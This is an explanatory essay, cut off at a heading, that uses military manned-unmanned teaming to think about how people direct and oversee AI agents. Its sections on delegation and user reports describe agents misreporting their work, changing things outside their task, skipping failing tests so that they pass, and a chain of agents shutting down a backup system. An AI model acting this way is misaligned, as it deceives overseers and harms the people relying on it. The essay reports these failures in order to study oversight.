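# Manned-unmanned teaming in military aviation as a model for directing AI agents

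## How crewed aircraft direct uncrewed ones

In manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), the crew of one military aircraft works with and directs one or more uncrewed aircraft on a shared mission. The longest-running American version pairs an attack helicopter, the AH-64 Apache, with a long-endurance drone, the MQ-1C Gray Eagle. A newer version pairs fighters with uncrewed jets that largely fly themselves. Both raise the question of who may see the information a machine collects while it works, change what it is doing, or call it back. The same question comes up with AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools, under a person's instructions. Armed forces have had to write down their answers because confusion over who controls an armed aircraft can kill people.

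The U.S. Army's field manual FM 3-04, *Army Aviation* (2020), defines MUM-T as the "integrated maneuver" of Army helicopters and uncrewed aircraft to carry out movement to contact (advancing to find the enemy), attack, reconnaissance and security tasks. Including drones in maneuver was a change for the Army, which had mostly used them to send video to headquarters. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems in the Maneuver Role*, written when he headed the Army's aviation branch, Lundy called the change "a fundamental shift". He wrote that a helicopter brigade's drones should move and fight as part of the formation, and that their operators should take part in the planning.

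The two aircraft complement each other. By the manual's figures, a Gray Eagle can stay up for 22 hours and climb to 25,000 feet, but it cruises at only about 80 knots. An Apache is faster and carries a cannon, rockets and up to 16 Hellfire missiles, but it has fuel for about two hours and people on the ground can hear it coming. So the drone watches while the helicopter waits out of earshot until there is a target.

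A Gray Eagle also has a human crew in a ground station. Under the U.S. Army's manual, once the aircraft have linked up, the helicopters' air mission commander is responsible for manoeuvring the drone and for directing its crew's "tactical focus". The drone's commander still has to clear its movements with the people who manage the airspace. The officer in the helicopter is therefore directing other people at least as much as a machine in this kind of teaming.

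### Five levels of access

A helicopter crew's access to a drone depends on the data link between the two aircraft. NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, divides that access into five levels of interoperability. For each level, the table gives its use by an Apache helicopter crew with a Gray Eagle drone and a counterpart for an AI agent. The last column is an analogy and is not part of the standard.

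| Level | What the NATO standard grants | Apache and Gray Eagle | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor data received indirectly | The ground station receives the drone's imagery and forwards it to the helicopter | Reading results that somebody else passes on |
| 2 | Sensor data received directly from the aircraft | The drone's live video appears in the Apache's cockpit | Reading the agent's output and activity log at first hand |
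| 3 | Control and monitoring of the payload | The Apache crew points the drone's camera | Steering its tools: what it searches, which files it opens |
| 4 | Control and monitoring of the aircraft, except launch and recovery | The Apache crew changes the drone's flight path | Redirecting it: changing its task or plan |
| 5 | Control and monitoring of launch and recovery | The drone's ground crew keeps this; the Apache's equipment stops at level 4 | Starting it and stopping it |

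At first, each level built on the one below it. An early NATO slide, *Interoperability Levels*, defines level 4 as level 3 plus control of the aircraft, and level 5 as level 4 plus launch and recovery. The third edition of the standard makes the levels independent, so one party can control the camera while another flies the aircraft. It also allows a grant of levels 3 to 5 to cover only control or only monitoring.

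The later scheme suits AI agents better. A company's security team might need the power to stop any agent immediately, without any say over what the agents work on. An auditor might need read-only access to everything. On a ladder, the security team would also have to hold every lower power.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, NATO's definition of a payload includes weapons as well as sensors, so "level 3" can mean either pointing a camera or handling a missile. Agents' tools vary just as widely, from a web search to a bank transfer. Second, a drone has to return to a runway before it can stop, whereas an operator can halt software in the middle of a step. Halting it does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending emails.

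The five levels measure how much access a crew has, not how autonomous the aircraft is, and the standard applies them both to aircraft that people fly remotely and to aircraft that fly themselves. One crew might lead a drone from waypoint to waypoint while another gives its drone an area to search and lets the software choose the route, yet both crews hold level 4. Conversely, a helicopter crew might receive only video from a nearby aircraft that is highly autonomous. With AI agents, someone with every permission over a chatbot that answers one question at a time has the same access as someone with every permission over an agent that works unattended all night, but they differ greatly in how well they can follow what the system is doing.

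### A missile shot with two crews

In a "remote" Hellfire engagement, the clearest example of this teaming, one aircraft marks the target with a laser and another fires. An instructor pilot described such a shot in the U.S. Army's *Aviation Digest* (2014). In May 2014 his unit, the 1-229th Attack Reconnaissance Battalion, sent two of the new AH-64E Apaches to a base in western Afghanistan to train for a week with a Gray Eagle unit. On the last night they rehearsed a full mission against a target on a training range.

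1. The Apaches took off without the drone's check-in details, as they might on a real mission, and their crews worked out its position on the way to the target area.
2. Over a level 2 link, the drone's video came up in the cockpit. At this level an Apache can also store targets that the drone is viewing and swing its own sight to look where the drone is looking.
3. The Gray Eagle's operator handed over the target in a five-line attack brief, the short fixed format that Army helicopter crews normally use with troops on the ground.
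4. The Apache crews verified that the range was clear and positively identified the target. A cockpit display showed them the safety zone for a missile that another aircraft is guiding.
5. The drone put its laser on the target. A laser-guided Hellfire steers towards the light that the target reflects.
6. The Apache fired one missile and called "Rifle" to the drone's operator, with a flight time of 19 seconds. The laser has to be on the target when the missile arrives. It hit.

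The Apache crews never took control of the drone during that shot. Level 2 video and a radio were enough. The responsibilities were divided as well: the drone's operator held the laser, the helicopter crew decided whether to fire, and either could have spoiled the shot. (The rules on who may authorise force come in a later section.)

An example in the U.S. Army's manual relies on the same division of labour. A team of Apaches is searching an area with a drone when the enemy attacks a friendly convoy elsewhere. The air mission commander tells the drone's commander to continue the search and takes the helicopters to the convoy. This works because the drone has a trained crew that can carry on the search on its own.

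### The first deployment

The week in western Afghanistan was part of the AH-64E's seven-month first deployment. The equipment had already performed well in a 2013 test in California, which *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014) describes. A Gray Eagle sent video to an Apache more than 100 kilometres away, and the Apache's crew used the video to direct artillery onto a target without leaving their assembly area. The older AH-64D could receive drone video at level 2, and the AH-64E's data link added levels 3 and 4.

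In the war zone the crews used much less of this. The battalion's commander later said that it had worked with drones in 60 percent of its missions, according to Breaking Defense's *Grey Eagle-Apache Run Shows Tech’s Not Enough; Ya Gotta Have Doctrine*. But the pilots mostly talked by radio to the operators of small drones and saw no video in the cockpit. This kind of teaming falls outside the NATO levels, because even level 1 requires sensor data rather than a spoken description. The everyday equivalent is asking a colleague what their agent found. Apache crews needed permission from higher headquarters to use Gray Eagles, and headquarters had many other uses for them. The 60 percent is a share of missions and doesn't show whether the drones made them go better.

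Permission was one obstacle among several. The pilot's account in the U.S. Army's bulletin lists others:

- An airworthiness rule barred crews from going above level 2 in flight anywhere except the National Training Center in California. The Army lifted it around the middle of 2014, as the article was going to press.
- The Gray Eagle operators had never trained to link up with an AH-64E, since most of their doctrine came from the Air Force's syllabus for the Predator drone.
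- The two sides used different attack briefs, nine lines against five, and had to agree on one.
- Level 3 control, which the crews tried on the ground, took several attempts, because they had to make the connection and obtain approval in the right order.

An Apache could in principle redirect a Gray Eagle, but for part of that deployment the rules allowed its crew only to watch the drone's video, and only when a headquarters could spare the drone. The equipment, the rules and the crews' practice each set a different limit on what crews could do, and the strictest one applied.

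Army officials at the time attributed the gap to doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate. "The technology works very well," one programme manager said at the briefing that Breaking Defense covered. "We're getting our arms around the doctrine." The same issue of the Army's bulletin contains good evidence for this view. A captain who coached units at a training centre in Germany wrote that he had asked maintenance staff what a MUM-T aircraft was, and that almost everyone gave a different answer. Planners also kept forgetting to invite the drone crews to briefings.

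But the view understates the equipment's limits. The Apache's new link worked on a single frequency band, and of the Army's drones only the Gray Eagle used it. The small drones that were available could not have sent video over that link, regardless of doctrine. Better doctrine could help the Army ration its scarce Gray Eagles, but it could not supply more of them. The deployment does show that installing a control link settles very little about who gets to use it, when, and with what training. An organisation that gives its staff a control panel for AI agents should expect to face the same questions.

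The Army has since made the order of events in Afghanistan its policy. It now fields new drones first, then uses soldiers' experience to revise the manuals quickly, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*. The U.S. Army's technical profiles for drone links, which build on the NATO standard, now include a handover process that lets one platform deal with several others at once.

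Apache teaming is also moving towards smaller and cheaper aircraft. AVweb's *Army Aviation Brigade Expands Drone Integration* describes how the 3rd Combat Aviation Brigade pairs small reconnaissance drones with its helicopters and trains soldiers to 3D-print drone parts. According to the aviation site BoltFlight, another brigade, the 1st, has activated a troop to work with Apaches using "launched effects", small drones that a helicopter can release in flight to scout ahead. In 2026 the defence news site TWZ reported that the Army also wants highly autonomous wingmen for its helicopters, an idea it is taking from the other services' jets.

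### Loyal wingmen

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed jet that accompanies crewed aircraft into combat. It differs from a Gray Eagle mainly in who does the flying. A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for steering a second aircraft, so software has to handle the flying and much of the tactics, while the pilot assigns tasks.

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed in Australia with the Royal Australian Air Force, has gone furthest in public trials. It was announced in December 2025 that an MQ-28 had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Woomera range in southern Australia. In June 2026, the US Pacific Air Forces announced that the aircraft would fly in Valiant Shield, a large military exercise, to refine tactics and test how much it adds to a force (D'Urso, 2026, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026*). By late July, it had become the first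 aircraft of its class to take part in a multinational joint operational exercise, according to *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut* (Sampson, 2026).

The MQ-28's first bomb drop, at the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California, became public on December 1, 2026. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, reported that the aircraft flew itself to a release position while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator then authorised the attack, and the aircraft released the bomb and landed itself. It showed much more autonomy than the Gray Eagle did in 2014. But the operator sat in a ground station, so we can learn little from the test about how a pilot in another cockpit would direct the aircraft. The next section covers a more relevant test, conducted with an F-22 fighter in October 2026.

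The first two designs in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme are General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, which Anduril calls Fury. The Air Force awarded the two companies the first production contracts in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It also awarded contracts for the mission autonomy software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Because the Air Force buys the software separately, an aircraft's behaviour could change a great deal while the airframe stays the same.

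By the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left Anduril's production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build faster (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*). News came on December 2 that a prototype, the YFQ-42, had launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay in an Air Force test (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

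In September 2026 the Air Force was also aiming for a larger fleet than it had recently been planning, with at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). Its stated aim in 2025 was to reach a first operational capability before the end of the decade.

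## Delegating a task instead of steering the machine

A pilot can direct an uncrewed aircraft by steering it, tasking it or teaming with it. Steering means controlling its movements, such as its heading or the angle of its camera. Tasking means giving it a job, such as patrolling an area, and letting its software work out how to fly. In teaming, each member has a role and coordinates with the others, so the pilot doesn't have to arrange every handover. This choice is separate from the levels of interoperability, which describe how much access the pilot has to the aircraft.

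Tasking and teaming both involve delegation, which means giving another party a task and the authority to decide how to do it, within stated limits. Uncrewed aircraft can also team with one another. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

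### An F-22 pilot gives the orders

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's FQ-44A, in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives" to the aircraft. According to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, the pilot decided what the aircraft should achieve, and its software turned each command into a series of tasks and manoeuvres. Crewed fighters had flown beside the Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes that summer without controlling them.

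In another F-22 test, the pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for CCA. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* lists commands to adjust waypoints, execute tactical manoeuvres, fly a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat. The pilot sent them from a cockpit interface called Bashi over a tactical data link. The same interface therefore offered both commands close to steering, such as adjusting a waypoint, and tasks, such as flying a patrol.

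An F-22 pilot first directed an MQ-20 in October 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025), which relied on General Atomics. Mobility Engineering Technology's *F-22 Pilot Controls Drone With Tablet* describes a flight in which the pilot gave the commands on a tablet. TWZ reports that tablets have become the usual first choice for controlling drones from the cockpit, though people have questioned how well they work, especially in single-seat jets. These tests show that a pilot can order a manoeuvre from a fighter's cockpit and have an uncrewed jet carry it out, but not that pilots fight better this way.

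### Five ways to delegate

"High-level directive" covers several kinds of order, which leave different amounts for the subordinate to decide. Christopher Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five methods. The table adapts his examples.

| Method | What the supervisor provides | What the subordinate must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state of the world to bring about | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | Put this airfield out of use |
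| Plan | A series of actions | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Fly an "airfield denial" mission |
| Negative constraint | Actions or states to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it can't | Do not fly through this valley |
| Stipulation | Actions or states to include | Include them, or report that it can't | Use this staging point and this rendezvous point |
| Policy | Priorities among possible outcomes | Get the best result by those priorities | Treat requests for weather data as low priority |

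Goals and plans are easy to confuse. A subordinate given a plan has done its duty once it has flown the mission, even if the airfield stays open, while one given a goal must still get the airfield closed and may use means the supervisor never thought of.

Supervisors can combine the methods. Miller and colleagues built a prototype called Playbook, named after a sports team's book of set moves. An operator picks "airfield denial" from a menu and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then specify the formation and the route, or press a button to have planning software fill in the rest. A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections. If the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that no plan is possible.

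Policy comes closest to what armed forces call commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when plans or communications fail. Policy suits orders that a commander has to give well in advance, for situations that nobody can list. Miller's group tried using it to share scarce radio bandwidth. A commander sets rules that give each kind of request a value between 0 and 1, and the software checks the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches.

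The bandwidth system also has an explicit procedure for handling disagreement along the chain of command. In Miller's illustration, a commander values a request at 0.9. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and has chosen to override subordinates, so the value becomes 0.5. The top commander values it at 0.7 and has chosen to average, which gives 0.6. Anyone can look up why the value changed at each step.

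Miller was describing proofs of concept. No single system had all five methods, and his group had not yet run rigorous tests with human operators. He also conceded that a badly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

### Testing delegation in a cockpit simulator

A simulator experiment with German Air Force pilots, published in 2021, supplies some of the missing evidence. Its designers built on a common way of specifying a task for an uncrewed vehicle, in five parts:

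- **Place:** a point, a line, an area or a moving object.
- **Action:** what the vehicle should do there.
- **Time:** when to start and how long to take.
- **Constraints:** the equipment the task needs, and any other task that has to come first.
- **Tactics:** the task's priority and the manner of doing it, such as fastest or with the least fuel.

The pilot selected a place on a map, then chose an action from a menu that showed only actions that fitted the context. The designers had preset many of the remaining settings, using interviews with fighter pilots. Planning software then put the task into a shared timeline. The pilot chose how much of this planning to leave to the software, which the designers called "scalable delegation". The pilot could let the software pick both the aircraft and the slot, name the aircraft, name the aircraft and the task's place in its queue, or fix the exact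 start time.

Eight experienced pilots took part, four Eurofighter pilots and four Tornado pilots. Each flew two missions with the planning software and two without it, scouting and attacking targets while surface-to-air missile sites appeared unexpectedly. The experimenters measured how long each delegation took, which errors the pilots made and which options they used.

The software saved an average of only 0.9 seconds on ordinary tasks (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62). This figure excludes delegations longer than 20 seconds, most of which were planned manually, so it probably understates the benefit. The software helped much more when inserting one task meant rescheduling others. Pilots made three planning errors by hand and two with the software. They took about 180 seconds to find and fix an error by hand and about 20 seconds with the software, which pointed out the conflict. Five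 errors are too few to test statistically.

Pilots could also hand a task to the whole group, and they did so in 81% of the situations that called for several aircraft. This was 9.5 seconds faster on average than ordering each aircraft separately. The software turned these group orders into 105 individual tasks, and pilots reassigned only nine, all of which the software had given to the pilot's own aircraft. For single tasks, though, pilots mostly chose the aircraft and the place in the queue themselves.

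The design was a response to problems in earlier work on teaming, in which researchers gave a whole mission goal to software aboard up to five aircraft, and the aircraft negotiated among themselves to divide the tasks. In fast-jet simulator trials reported in 2013, this much autonomy reduced pilots' situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) and their ability to control the aircraft, and it made them complacent. The 2021 system put one planner in the pilot's own aircraft and displayed the plan, so the pilot could see the effect of each order.

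It isn't clear that this cured the complacency. In a second set of full missions, pilots trusted the aircraft enough to monitor them very little, and the experimenters counted that trust as a success. Low monitoring is harmless while the aircraft work properly, but the experimenters wrote that future studies should build more failures into the software to make it realistic. The experiment is good evidence that pilots can delegate quickly and correct a plan they dislike, but weak evidence that they would notice an aircraft doing the wrong thing.

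### Can an AI agent act on intent?

The military model applies to AI agents only if an agent can act on a person's intent and preserve that intent when it passes work to another agent.

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues that agents can act on intent and that the military should treat them as subordinates under a commander. His model is "mission command", in which commanders plan centrally and subordinates decide how to carry out the plan. The hardest test of mission command is whether subordinates keep serving the commander's intent when they can't reach the commander. An agent that runs on a vendor's distant servers fails that test as soon as the connection drops, so Nichols wants units to run models on equipment they control.

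His evidence comes from AI agents he has run in his basement as a hobby since 2023. There are now dozens of them, and they look for underpriced AI hardware around the clock, including when he is unreachable. He says he knows that agents can receive intent because he failed at conveying it, refined it and eventually learned. He acknowledges the limits of this evidence: "nobody audits me but me". Bargain hunting also has a clear measure of success and its failures do little harm, while neither is true of many military tasks.

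Nichols proposes to judge agents by their results on individual tasks, much as a unit certifies its people. In his example, one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, then twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen a lieutenant run a long operation can safely assume a great deal about the lieutenant's simpler skills, but the same inference is unreliable for agents. Calling an agent a "subordinate" can therefore mislead a commander about what it can do.

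Nichols draws another, weaker argument from a national security memorandum of June 2026, which called for rules to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". He reasons that only something able to break a rule can respect it, and that subordinates have this ability and tools don't. But the phrase could mean only that a system accepts orders solely from authorised people, which ordinary access controls can achieve.

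His practical proposal doesn't depend on that point. About six officers would each command a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten humans, including the commander, and would start with intelligence and cyber operations, without using physical force. It would record its mission orders, the agents' taskings and every human intervention, which would provide much better evidence than work done in a basement.

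### Does intent survive being passed on?

A commander's order often goes through several people before anyone acts on it, and an AI agent can likewise hand parts of a job to other agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow two ideas from research on human organisations to explain what can go wrong.

The "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. The researchers argue that this zone is very wide for current AI systems, because a model complies unless a request breaks a hard rule from its safety training or its system instructions. Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut a team's cloud costs, intending it to cut waste. The agent asks a second agent to find the largest expenses, and the second asks a third to shut down the largest one, which is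 the backup system. Each request looks acceptable on its own, so no agent in the chain has a reason to stop. The researchers want agents that can recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or to refer to a human.

An "authority gradient", a term from aviation, is a gap in rank, skill or experience that is large enough to hinder communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give too vague an order, and the junior one may keep quiet about a problem. A more capable AI agent might likewise give a less capable one a task that is too hard. Training has made the recipient agreeable and inclined to follow instructions, so it might not object. That would undermine Miller's methods, most of which require the subordinate to report when it can't comply.

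The framework's main safeguard is "contract-first decomposition". An agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, it must keep dividing the task until each piece can be checked. This works well for software with good automated tests but poorly for a strategy memo, which can give bad advice even if every paragraph passes a check. The framework is also a proposal, based on organisational research rather than trials of agents passing orders along a chain.

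### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) gives some evidence on both premises. The study covers 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It counts "delegation failures", cases in which an agent handled a job in a way its user had not expected, and excludes plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model classified the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. Its labels agreed well with human ones, although it missed about a third of the failures.

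| Group of failures | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction or leaving an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting work that the agent did not do |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Changing things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows |
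| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passing a check while missing its purpose |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. In a direct test of this, 73 experienced users read written scenarios and each rated five kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost uncorrelated with how many of these users had experienced it.

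Agents have a mixed record of acting on intent. Adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of reports over the 18 months, which is consistent with models getting better at following instructions, but the share of reports about agents running on too long or wasting resources grew. The researchers suggest this may be because people now delegate larger jobs. If so, complaints have shifted from agents ignoring orders toward agents not stopping when they should, which is a failure to act on the purpose of the order.

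The reports also fit the idea of a wide zone of indifference. Users described 276 cases of an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 81 of an agent asking when it should have carried on. Part of that gap may come from what people choose to post, since the 73 users rated needless questions as one of the least serious failures. Only 42 reports concerned agents that delegated to other agents beyond what the user had authorised, so the DeepMind researchers' main worry, about chains of agents, remains largely untested.

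Users expected the kinds of failure they judged more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to command agents by intent, because a commander who delegates broadly relies on subordinates' reports. One complaint in ten was about an agent that had misreported its own actions.

### One order for two recipients

The five-part task order shows where a wingman and an AI agent differ. The two orders below are invented.

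| Part | Wingman | Coding agent | What the coding order leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The patrol box north of the tanker aircraft | The checkout folder of the payments code | Whether the agent may read or change anything that the folder depends on |
| Action | Fly a combat air patrol | Fix the bug that charges some customers twice | What counts as a fix: removing the cause, blocking the second charge or refunding it afterwards |
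| Time | 14:10 to 14:40 | Finish by 17:00 | What to do at 17:00 with a half-finished change |
| Constraints | Stay south of the river; keep 20 minutes of spare fuel; no weapon release without human approval | All tests must pass; do not touch the live database | Whether the agent may edit the tests, install software or email a colleague |
| Tactics | Radar off; protecting the tanker comes first | Make the smallest change that works | Smallest in lines of code, or in effect on customers |

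A pilot who tells an uncrewed aircraft to "fly a combat air patrol" is choosing from a set of predefined tasks. Engineers have written and tested the behaviour for that task, and the pilot has trained with it. The aircraft still makes many choices, but nobody has to forbid actions outside that behaviour, such as landing at a civilian airport for fuel. An AI agent told to "fix the bug" puts together its own series of steps from whatever its tools allow, and no list of prohibitions can cover them all. One Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Mittal and colleagues point out that older automated systems worked within fixed sets of actions, whereas today's agents interpret loosely worded instructions and have much more discretion.

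One remedy is to make the list fixed again. If the agent can edit only one folder and run only the existing tests, most of the last column disappears, but some of the reason for using an agent does too. Another is to add a line stating the commander's intent, which the five-part form lacks: "Customers must be charged exactly once, and no fix today is better than a fix that leaves our records unreliable." That line settles several of the open questions if the agent applies it.

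The person giving the order can check this by asking for the plan first. Mittal and colleagues recommend such "dry runs" for consequential or vaguely specified tasks, and the German pilots' timeline served a similar purpose. But 11.5% of the failures reported on Reddit were departures from the expected course of work, including from plans users had already approved. One participant in the study now reads every change an agent makes before accepting it, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

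## How many aircraft or agents one person can direct

Span of control is the number of subordinates, aircraft or agents that one person can direct effectively. It depends on how much attention each one needs and what else the person has to do, so someone who reads every change an agent makes can't run many agents at once.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study how people supervise robots use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can direct at once. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes.

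*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes 30 seconds to give. While the first aircraft works alone, the operator can attend to four others, which makes five in all.

That schedule has no slack. If two aircraft need help at once, one of them has to wait, and the operator also needs time to notice a problem and remember what that aircraft was doing. A later correction therefore adds waiting time to the denominator:

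*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

With 30 seconds of waiting, the number of aircraft the operator can direct drops from five to three (120 ÷ 60 + 1), even though the aircraft are as capable as before.

Both versions assume that the operator has no other work, which is never true of a fighter pilot. In the first example, each aircraft takes 30 seconds out of every 150, a fifth of the operator's time. A pilot who needs 60% of their time for flying and fighting could direct only two aircraft.

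### Ratios for fighter pilots

Proposals have ranged from three to eight Collaborative Combat Aircraft per crewed fighter, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). It isn't clear which number the Air Force now expects. In October's test, the F-22 pilot directed one drone.

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned on December 1, 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He meant the information coming back to the pilot, who has to decide where to point and what to shoot. He wants those decisions to be as simple as using a phone, however complex the machinery behind them. Fan-out doesn't capture this problem well, because it counts the time spent on each machine but not the work of combining their reports.

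Before the Apache received its control link, the Army studied a much easier case, with one drone for each two-person crew. Durbin and Hicks tested ten Apache pilots in a simulator for *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (2009). After each mission the pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, where a higher number means less spare capacity. The Army required a rating of 6 or lower and wanted 5 or lower. The copilot-gunners, who handled the drone's camera, averaged 2.6, compared with the 3.0 they estimated for similar missions without a drone. They said the extra sensor added work but made targets easier to find.

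Two senior Army pilots watched every mission and rated the copilot-gunners' workload at 4.9, still within the requirement but much closer to its limit. Durbin and Hicks suggest that observers often notice mistakes the crew miss. The copilot-gunners sometimes left radio calls unanswered or let their own helicopter's sight drift to the end of its travel. Some asked for level 4 control of the drone and were then too busy to take it. Two people could manage one drone, but the crews' own ratings probably understated how hard it was.

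Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, modelled a harder case at the Air Force Institute of Technology, in which one fighter pilot with three drones faced four enemy aircraft. They took timings from video of nine former military pilots flying this scenario in a simulator. Their software scores the workload of each task and combines the scores of tasks that overlap. A combined score above about 60 means the pilot has more to do than one person can do well.

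The average score was 42 with the drones and 34 without them. In a typical run, the score passed 60 twice, both times when a radio message arrived. Across 1,000 runs, an average of 1.6 of the four enemy aircraft survived when the pilot had drones, compared with 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. But a lone pilot is a weak baseline, and a pilot with three human wingmen would have been a fairer one.

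Andrews (2020) concluded in *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis based on the same work, that a pilot could command up to three drones with an acceptable workload. The published comparison was between three drones and none, so it doesn't show whether four would be too many. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues review earlier experiments in which operators struggled with three or more vehicles. In one of them, operators with four vehicles were overloaded for most of the mission, particularly when they had to communicate.

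### From five drones to a hundred

In a NASA experiment reported in *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), 15 pilots controlled one, three and five simulated drones from a ground station, for 40 minutes each time. The pilots sent the drones to circle over assigned areas for set periods and kept them clear of other traffic. They had no extra automation when they controlled more drones.

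| Average result | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Tasks completed per drone | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Time a drone circled beyond its assigned period | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Total workload rating | 32 | 66 | 76 |

Five drones completed more tasks than three, but the two extra drones added only 3.4 tasks in total. The third row is effectively waiting time, because a drone that had finished its task kept circling until the pilot attended to it. Safety suffered less. Pilots were responsible for only three losses of safe separation in the whole experiment, so they seem to have put the urgent work of keeping aircraft apart ahead of the routine work of attending to waiting drones. One pilot called five drones "definitely the workload max", even though none of the pilots had to fly an aircraft of their own as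 well.

A study of delivery drones found no such limit. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, had six pilots supervise 25 to 30 simulated drones in one hour-long session and 80 to 100 in another. The researchers estimated workload from wearable sensors and the pilots' own ratings. Overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between sessions.

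They overstated the results when they wrote that these "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make pilots perform worse. Six pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them did the larger session second, after an hour's practice. Wing, the company that operates the drones, also helped run the study.

Still, the gap between five drones and a hundred is too wide for those flaws to explain. It is probably mainly due to a difference in the pilots' jobs. Wing's drones fly their own routes and handle most surprises without help, while the pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather and pauses operations if necessary. Pausing is one decision about the whole fleet, so an extra drone adds almost no interaction time. A fighter pilot who has to choose a separate task for each wingman is in much the same position as the NASA pilots.

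### Applying the estimate to AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long agents work between contacts with a person. The AI company measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

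If an agent works for 45 seconds at a time and a person takes 45 seconds to read the result and reply, that person can direct two agents, a fan-out of two. If the agent works for 45 minutes and the review takes five, fan-out is ten. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, fan-out is four. These review times are assumptions, but an agent that works for longer usually leaves more to review. If working time and review time both double, fan-out stays the same.

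A more basic problem is that neglect time covers only acceptable work, while Anthropic measured when the agent stopped, regardless of the quality of its work. If an agent goes wrong after three minutes and carries on for another 42, its neglect time is three minutes. With a 15-minute review, that gives a fan-out of 1.2.

### How closely people watch

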